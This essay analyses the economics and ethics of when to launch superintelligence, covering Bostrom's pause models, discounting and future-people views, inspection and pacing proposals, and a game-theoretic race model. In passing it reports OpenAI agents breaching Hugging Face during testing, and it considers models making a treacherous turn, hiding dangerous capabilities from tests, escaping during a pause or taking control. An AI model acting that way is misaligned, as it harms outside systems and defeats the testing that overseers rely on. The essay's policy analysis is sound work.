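This advice depends heavily on rates of progress that Bostrom invented for illustration. He also assumes that a dangerous system does no harm until its makers launch it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. If a much stronger system could escape during the pause, the months Bostrom counts on for making it safe could be among the most dangerous. Building such a system early, after little preparation, would then be a serious mistake.

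He also considers a model with safety tests, in which nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe will fail most of its tests. People can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. In every case people do better on average with testing, because they wait longest when the system looks most dangerous.

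But these gains are small, at most about 4% in Bostrom's measure of overall value, and they assume that dangerous systems tend to fail. If a system were capable of a treacherous turn, good results would be harmful because they would encourage people to launch sooner.

A medical breakthrough before the launch would also justify a longer pause. If mortality fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the first scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Several readers asked why he didn't give more weight to research on ageing as a safer way to save the same lives. Bostrom agreed that such research would give people more time, but said progress had been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed it up.

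Bostrom also warns that a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computers could keep improving while training stopped, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once training resumed. A temporary halt might also become permanent. His models leave out these risks, which is one reason he says they don't by themselves support any particular policy.

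### Why Jones reaches such different answers

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Jones considers a society in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the wealth they have gained. Jones asks how much total risk they should accept before stopping.

How much risk it is rational to accept depends mainly on utility, economists' measure of how much people benefit from what they consume. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income adds the same benefit, Jones finds that people should accept a total risk of about a third. With greater risk aversion, the figure drops to around 2%.

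A simplified example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and life is currently worth 6 units of utility. With logarithmic utility, each year of growth adds 0.1 units. A 1% risk of losing a life worth 6 units lowers expected utility by 0.06, so people should continue. As they get richer, they have more to lose. After 40 years life is worth 10 units, the annual expected loss has risen to 0.1, and they should stop. By then they have run a total extinction risk of 33%.

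Now suppose utility is more sharply curved, so that each doubling of income is worth only a quarter as much as the one before. The benefit of another year of growth then shrinks so quickly that people should stop after less than three years, at a total risk of just over 2%. Even unlimited wealth would add only half a unit of utility to a life worth 6 units, so it could not justify a risk above about 8%.

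The tolerable risk rises again, to about 25%, if AI also halves mortality. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does, because each one gives people another year of what they already enjoy. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. Halving mortality would increase their discounted life expectancy from 50 years to 67, which is enough to justify a one-off risk of 25% even if they became no richer.

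An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

Together, Jones and Bostrom show that the case for accepting a high risk depends on AI making people live much longer. If AI would mainly make them richer, a risk-averse society should accept very little risk. The evidence about medicine is therefore crucial, and it is much weaker for ageing than for infections and cancer.

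### Smaller gains and worse failures

Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but it is conservative only if superintelligence can stop ageing. He also considers a gain of just 20 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 33%, which is still much higher than most estimates of the risk, but this limit applies only to the choice between launching now and never launching.

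The difference is larger when people can wait. If we replace 1,400 years with 60 in the formula from Bostrom's appendix, and safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%. A 50% risk then justifies a delay of more than 19 years instead of 9.4. A government that doubted that ageing would end would have good reason to wait much longer, even if it cared only about people alive today.

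His models also treat failure as instant death. Commenters on LessWrong objected that some failures could be worse. For example, a few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit of 97% would fall to just under 49%.

Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the acceptable probability of misalignment would be higher than his figures for extinction.

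### Counting only existing people

All these results assume the person-affecting view, so they give no weight to the loss of future generations. One critic on LessWrong called this view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

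The comparison with earlier generations is unfair in one respect, because they had no technology that offered a realistic chance of ending ageing, so gambling would not have been rational by Bostrom's calculation. But suppose people in 1900 could have taken a drug with a 50% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life and a 50% chance of ending humanity. In his simplest model, they should have taken it if they had no prospect of a safer one. There would then have been a 50% chance that nobody alive today would exist.

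Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral outlook, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but a less convincing one of how he presents the conclusions. In the paper, he states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. If future people count, the operation also endangers everyone who would otherwise be born, so the comparison with a single patient no longer fits.

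Bostrom's models also leave out some interests of existing people. Many people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since some people would prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents'. He accepts that the wish for humanity to continue needs a different analysis, which he set aside. This gap is significant because a living person who has that wish loses something if humanity dies out, even on a view that counts only her interests.

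### Who gains and who bears the risk

A single launch date would suit some people much better than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of dying as low as the one Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so she loses no expected lifespan by waiting another year. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year, if safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, a launch is in her interest at any risk below about a third. If the launch came only once that risk had fallen to 20%, she would have waited too long, while the 20-year-old would still be much better off with further delay.

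Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that people who are sick, poor or unhappy have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which he argues would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposite view, that people over about 70 have already had a full life. He thinks old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

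Bostrom's argument for an earlier launch on behalf of the worst off assumes that they would share in the benefits. If new treatments were expensive, or if the owners of the technology kept most of the gains, poor people would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else for a smaller reward. Bostrom says these questions fall outside the paper, but they affect whether an earlier launch would be in poor people's interest.

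Average life expectancy can also rise in ways that are deeply unjust. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in his models could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would approve of killing 96% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years, but this would then pass his simplest test, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. He has replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are fair, but they mean that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

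### Häggström's charge of accelerationism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his own views on AI, was shocked by the paper. He thinks readers will take away the surgery comparison and the advice to move quickly, while Bostrom can deflect objections by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future people.

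The charge is partly fair, because Bostrom does find that in many scenarios people should reach general AI sooner than they otherwise would. But under his simplest model, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects safety research to reduce it by 10% a year should delay the launch until about 2035. At a 95% risk, the delay would be more than 15 years. Few accelerationists would accept either delay. Häggström correctly notes that some of the calculations favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, but those calculations assume that safety research makes little or no progress and that people don't discount the future. With no progress and a 3% discount rate, it would be best never to launch.

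Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent, which he complains Bostrom doesn't mention. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds are. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would be appalled by the trade, and expects them to reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

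When another critic made a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that in the surgery example the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision". He said an analysis of the odds can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", and hopes to help people influence those processes for the better.

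Bostrom is right that a patient needs to know the odds before she can give informed consent, so his calculations could help a public that was deciding for itself. But the comparison with surgery fails because one operation is performed on 8 billion patients, including those who refuse it. A 60-year-old head of an AI company might reasonably accept a 20% risk of death for a chance of living for centuries, but that doesn't give him the right to accept it for everyone else.

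## Whether the argument depends on future generations

Bostrom's 2026 calculations give no weight to people who might live in the future. In 1984 Derek Parfit showed how much excluding future people could matter by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill 80 million more, making it about 1% worse if only existing people count. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

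The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on moral questions, such as whether it matters that people exist in the future and, if so, whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the last.

### What one percentage point is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has ten trillion stars and each could support ten billion people, it has room for a hundred billion trillion people at a time. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. This looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

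Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only the years people spend waiting, while extinction loses all the years that would have followed. If the settled future would last a billion years, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction means an average loss of ten million years, the same as a delay of that length. People can realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so on the impersonal view almost any gain in safety is worth such a delay.

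Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* shows that the argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, ten million billion lives lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom proposed that anyone who accepts this reasoning should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

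If only people alive today count, a crude comparison of expected deaths justifies a delay of only about 15 months to remove one percentage point of risk. The impersonal view, which also counts future people, justifies a delay about eight million times as long. Forecasts of catastrophe vary much less. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is about 800 times the 0.12% that the sceptics gave after eight weeks of argument. The moral view chosen can therefore affect the answer at least as much as the forecast.

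Bostrom already recognised this in 2003, so the 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it looks. He wrote that if no living person would benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster roughly on the scale of poverty and disease. If some living people might benefit, they would need the technology before they died, so someone who counted only existing people would have to balance speed against safety. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, also notes that the person-affecting view favours speed.

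Still, the impersonal view justifies only a finite wait. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 9.4 years. We can apply the same kind of rule to the impersonal view by replacing each person's chance of dying with the share of humanity's future that a year's delay would lose. If that future would last a billion years, the best wait is about 170 years, by which time the risk has fallen to one in 100 million.

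But something else could end humanity during those 170 years. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, which a safe superintelligence would remove. The best wait is then only about 37 years, and the remaining risk from AI is about 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two kinds of danger in this way, so it could find a risk of a few per cent acceptable for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the total danger, presumably because such people would launch sooner.

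### Why lasting danger lowers the stakes

To expect a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries, we have to assume that the risk of extinction will average about one in ten million per century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to ask what happens if the risk stays high instead. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*, concluding that pessimism usually weakens the case for preventing extinction.

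Let p be the risk of extinction this century, r the risk in each later century, and v the value of a century that humanity survives. Suppose r is 20%. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next one, a 64% chance of surviving the one after that as well, and so on. Adding 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and all the later terms gives 5, which is 1 ÷ r. Humanity has a 1 − p chance of surviving this century in the first place, so the expected value of the future is

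v(1 − p) ÷ r

and lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.01v ÷ r.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of removing one percentage point now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05v |
| 2% | 50 | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10v |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 100,000v |

Cutting this century's existential risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human history if each later century carries a one-in-five risk, and a thousand years if later centuries are fairly safe. The value of the cut is 0.01v ÷ r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk in each later century. This century's risk doesn't appear in the expression, so a high risk now lowers the value of the cut only if it persists in later centuries.

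In Thorstad's simplest version, every century carries the same risk. Halving a 20% risk this century is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the reduction is ten times as large but the future it protects is a tenth as long.

Later centuries might have more people or better lives, which would raise all these values. But this growth matters most if humanity survives long enough to benefit from it. If each century is worth v more than the one before, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v when every century carries a 20% risk and 50v when every century carries a 0.2% risk. Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little if the remaining risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century would lengthen humanity's expected future by only about 56 years.

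These values are small only by comparison with Bostrom's. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so 0.05v is 40 billion years. The same one-point cut would save existing people about 3.2 billion years, if they have 40 years left on average. Counting future people makes the cut about 12 times as valuable even if every later century has a 20% risk, and 2,500 times as valuable if the risk is 0.1%. Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction may be well worth paying for, but his argument counts against treating it as vastly more important than problems such as poverty.

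### Whether the danger will pass

The best reply to Thorstad is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, people have recently gained the power to destroy themselves and haven't yet learned to control it, but will be much safer once they do. *High risk, low reward* calculates how much this would raise the value of reducing risk now. The table assumes a 20% risk in each dangerous century and shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

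| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v |

Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries but only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. If people would almost certainly die out later, surviving this century gains them little. The reply works only if the risk soon falls very low.

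Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. He finds Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague. He also considers what would happen if nations united and acted for everyone. A country with 5% of the world's population would then care about twenty times as many people, which would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks the pessimists need a much larger change than that.

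Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Governments may also spend too little, since each would prefer that others paid.

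Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A few colonists on Mars probably couldn't do much to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the case for prevention doesn't require confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that later centuries will carry a 0.1% risk and a 90% chance that they will carry a 20% risk. Removing one percentage point of risk now is then worth 1.045v on average, about twenty times as much as if the 20% risk were certain. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance. But we shouldn't push this reasoning too far. A 1% chance of a billion-year future would contribute 1,000v and far outweigh everything else, which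 begins to look like fanaticism.

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every risk, but he sets the argument aside. The argument matters a great deal here because optimists and pessimists both expect superintelligence to be that powerful. Bostrom suggests in his 2026 paper that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If he is right, surviving the arrival of AI would be worth far more than surviving an ordinary dangerous century. A permanent ban would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers, so on the impersonal view a long delay would be better than never building superintelligence.

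The hope is far from certain. An obedient superintelligence could help people invent more dangerous weapons, and an entity strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could become a permanent dictator. If the sceptics are right that AI is a normal technology, it gives us no special reason to expect later centuries to be safe.

### When a long future could be miserable

All these calculations treat survival as good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. Longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to make the long-term future go well, can accept this if they maximise expected value, but it is a problem for them if they give extra weight to bad outcomes.

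Suppose extinction is worth 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one −100. If survival has a 70% chance of leading to the happy future and a 30% chance of leading to the miserable one, its expected value is 40, so it is better than extinction. A risk-averse rule might start with the worst outcome, −100, and weight the possible gain of 200 by the square of its probability. Survival is then worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction.

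Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, and that such a rule can imply that longtermists should hasten extinction. He leaves open whether they should accept that conclusion or give up one of the assumptions behind it.

A small change in the probabilities undoes the reversal. If the chance of a happy future rose from 70% to 75%, survival would be worth 12.5 under the same rule. A risk-averse longtermist could therefore work to make a miserable future less likely instead of giving up on humanity. But Pettigrew's argument still shows that preventing extinction isn't enough. A safety measure that gave one government permanent control of AI might save humanity from extinction and still make the future worse.

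### What present people's interests support

Shulman and Thornley avoid these disputes by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider a ten-year American programme, costing less than $400 billion, to reduce the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

In a world of 9 billion people, an American would have at least a five-ninths chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, a low figure for an American agency, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit comes ten years later and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. They estimate that about $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive. The programme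 therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to future generations or people in other countries.

The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar, but they support it mainly with their own judgment. The programme also has limited relevance to AI in particular, because most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics and they allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But at the same prices, the benefits to living Americans would cover the cost of that $10 billion if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 50,000.

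Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future generations would justify policies too extreme for a democracy to adopt. Voters would soon remove a government that gave the argument full weight, since such a government might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, and keep people in sealed underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation.

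They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass its test and further ones reduce the risk by less. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second a quarter of a point.

Refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe are an exception. They would save too few living people to pass the usual test, but they might save humanity. Shulman and Thornley would base their funding on how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American paid $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. Many people might agree to this if they thought about it. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but the figure was 50% among those asked to consider the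 long-term consequences.

The two moral views lead to similar policies on safety spending because the cheapest measures benefit both present and future people. They differ much more on delaying AGI. A government can justify a large safety budget by the interests of its present citizens, but it would usually need to appeal to the interests of future people to justify a delay of several decades.

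## What taking the risk seriously asks for in practice

Someone who accepts that AI calls for precaution still has to choose among very different precautions. The table lists six, from the cheapest to the most expensive. A person who expects general AI to go well can still support safety research, but would have to be far more pessimistic to support a ban.

| Measure | Cost if the danger proves unreal | How much pessimism it requires |
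|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | Money and researchers' time | Very little |
| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Some money and secrecy | Very little |
| Defensive technology | Little, since vaccines and secure software are useful anyway | Very little |
| Tools for slowing AI down | Monitoring of companies and computers | A fair chance that people will need the tools |
| A short pause once general AI exists | Deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented | A risk of a few per cent |
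| A global ban | Decades of lost cures and growth | A high risk and little hope of reducing it otherwise |

Even a doubter like Cowen pays for some safety research. The serious disagreements are about the other measures.

### Inspection and defence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading AI company give a team of independent evaluators, such as METR's, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

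Inspection could do harm if it reassured people too much. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the best evidence from METR's 2026 report on the company. Evaluators who can't publish the evidence they see may help the company improve, but everyone else has to trust their conclusions without being able to check them.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten. He calls this d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", though the "d" also stands for other things. Better air filters, for example, would protect people from both an engineered virus and flu.

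The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the technologies themselves. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would change the danger from nuclear missiles more if it came before many countries had them. But he also fears dominant "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe that almost no defence could prevent. He thinks easily made self-replicating machines might be one. The only protection against such a recipe would be to avoid the research that leads to it, which is close to what Joy proposed in 2000.

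Defensive tools can also help attackers. Kurzweil points out that a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry a bomb there. Any of these defences might also fail against a superintelligence, which could look for ways round them.

### The ability to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement was published a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the July breach, and the number of signatories has since reached 1,386. They warn that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

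The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, a supporter, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can agree to prepare without agreeing that the time to act has come. The signatories' request is an example of the option value that Sunstein describes.

Even the signatories disagree about whether to use such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pacing will work only if countries do it together, and that a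 bad version could make things worse.

In *Coordinated pausing*, which predates the letter, Alaga and Schuett suggest one possible mechanism. Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer and rival companies would pause. This would place little burden on companies if no model failed, but the tests would miss any dangerous capabilities that a model hid.

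Taking the risk seriously also means deciding whether to start with domestic rules or an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The group had earlier published a plan that put international agreement before serious American regulation, but it now thinks America might do better to start with its own rules, which could take effect sooner but would not bind foreign rivals.

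### A short pause or a global ban

Bostrom recommends a short pause once general AI exists, and supporting it requires little pessimism. At today's death rate, and with the rapid early safety progress in his example, the pause makes sense if the risk is above about 1%. Once safety progress slows to 25% a year, pausing makes sense only if the risk is above about 3%.

If the system was safe all along, a four-month pause would lead to about 20 million deaths, on the extreme assumption that the system would have prevented every death from the day of its launch. The real figure would be lower because doctors would need time to test and deliver new treatments.

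Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it would help. Countries might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. Officials might produce rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and later use it for other purposes.

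He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. Several of his warnings are also reasons to prepare early. Countries would find it harder to cheat if they already had a reliable way to check on one another, and officials might write better rules if they had practised on weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their ban would be much harder to enforce than a ban on one product, because inspectors would have to track computer chips and tell forbidden from permitted research.

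Supporters of an international halt concede that it would have serious drawbacks. People would lose useful AI, America would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. A halt could also create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

Whether a permanent ban is justified depends heavily on the size of the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate is high enough to justify one, but the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is not, even if success would add only 20 years to the average life. Someone who also cares about future generations could support a long halt at a much lower risk.

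### Where Kurzweil and Bostrom agree

Kurzweil says people have a moral duty to realise the promise of AI while reducing the peril. He doubts governments can usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad, but he does want guidelines. One of the Asilomar principles he singles out is "failure transparency", which means people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. That would require much the same incident reports and investigations that Amodei and METR want.

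Kurzweil also expects early regulation to contain mistakes, and thinks the important question is how quickly policymakers can learn from them. Bostrom similarly worries about badly designed rules. Both therefore have reason to support research, testing, honest reports of failures, and rules that officials can revise, and neither wants to give up superintelligence permanently.

Kurzweil and Bostrom have more reason to disagree about who should control the technology. Kurzweil wants many people to share the powers of AI, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. But Bostrom's pause works only if all the owners of a finished system can hold it back, which is much easier when there are few owners. Governments could spread the products and profits widely while letting only a few closely inspected companies build the most powerful systems, but those companies would have the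 concentrated power that Kurzweil hopes to avoid.

### Why companies may race anyway

People can accept that AI is dangerous and still hurry to build it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree the industry may soon have to slow down, but that no company can realistically do so alone. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) uses a simple game to explain why.

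Two players, which could be companies or countries, are racing to launch general AI. If the AI is safe, the player who launches it gets its whole value, V, and the other gets nothing. If it isn't safe, the catastrophe costs each player D, including the one who held back. Let π be the probability that the AI is safe and I the cost of launching it. Launching first is then worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival launch is worth

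−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect which is better. Launching first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose safe AI would be worth 20, launching it costs 8, and the chance that it is safe is 80%.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Launch first | Let the rival launch |
|---|---|---|
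| 100 | −12 | −20 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 |

However large the loss from a catastrophe, a player loses 8 more by waiting than by launching. Yet both would be better off if neither launched, since they would lose nothing. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where players launch even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region covers every value of V between I ÷ π and (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. In the example, it runs from 10 to 35 if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and from 10 to 260 if the loss is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes it more likely that the players will launch when they shouldn't.

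Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance. The advantage of launching first rises from 8 to 18 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and to 108 if it means a loss of 1,000. The players who most fear a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan argues that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, have all used this reasoning to justify competing.

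The result assumes that the rival will launch if you don't. If a player in the first example could trust its rival to wait, waiting would be worth 0 and launching −12, so it would wait too. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. But players in a race can still make agreements if each can check what the other is doing, so the case for inspection is even stronger than its low cost suggests.

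Trust isn't always enough to prevent a launch. If safe AI were worth 50 instead of 20, launching would be worth 12 even if the rival was certain to wait. The rival would lose 20, for a combined loss of 8. Tan also warns that inspection could set off a final sprint when a player learns that its rival is about to launch.

Tan would therefore change what the players stand to gain and lose. A company might have to deposit a large sum before launching, and forfeit it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, or 200 in the first example. Under his formula, the company loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe. If it lost the deposit after any uncertified launch, as his written description says, 40 would be enough. No company could deposit enough to match human extinction under either version,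 but a smaller deposit could still discourage launches that risk a lesser disaster.

The players could also agree to share the value of safe AI. In the example, the loser would need about 42% of it, and this share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. But a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could also break the agreement.

### Calls, pauses and refusals in 2026

Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it leads people to change these incentives. The breach of Hugging Face was an early test of this prediction. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and paused work on its most capable models again in September. That is more restraint than a simple reading of Tan's model would suggest. But his game is about launching finished general AI, and a company can stop training for a few weeks without dropping out of the race.

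The breach also helped persuade Amodei that progress should be slower. His other reason is AI's growing role in building its successors. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

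Once evaluators are in place, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, though he does not want to halt training. Some of these agreements would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during internal testing.

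In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain from rules that slow everyone down. Amodei's argument could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limits.

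International agreement looks harder still. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He would be asking China to accept limits while America tried to keep it behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he believes that, he sees AI as a winner-takes-all contest, and Tan expects players in such contests to ignore the danger.

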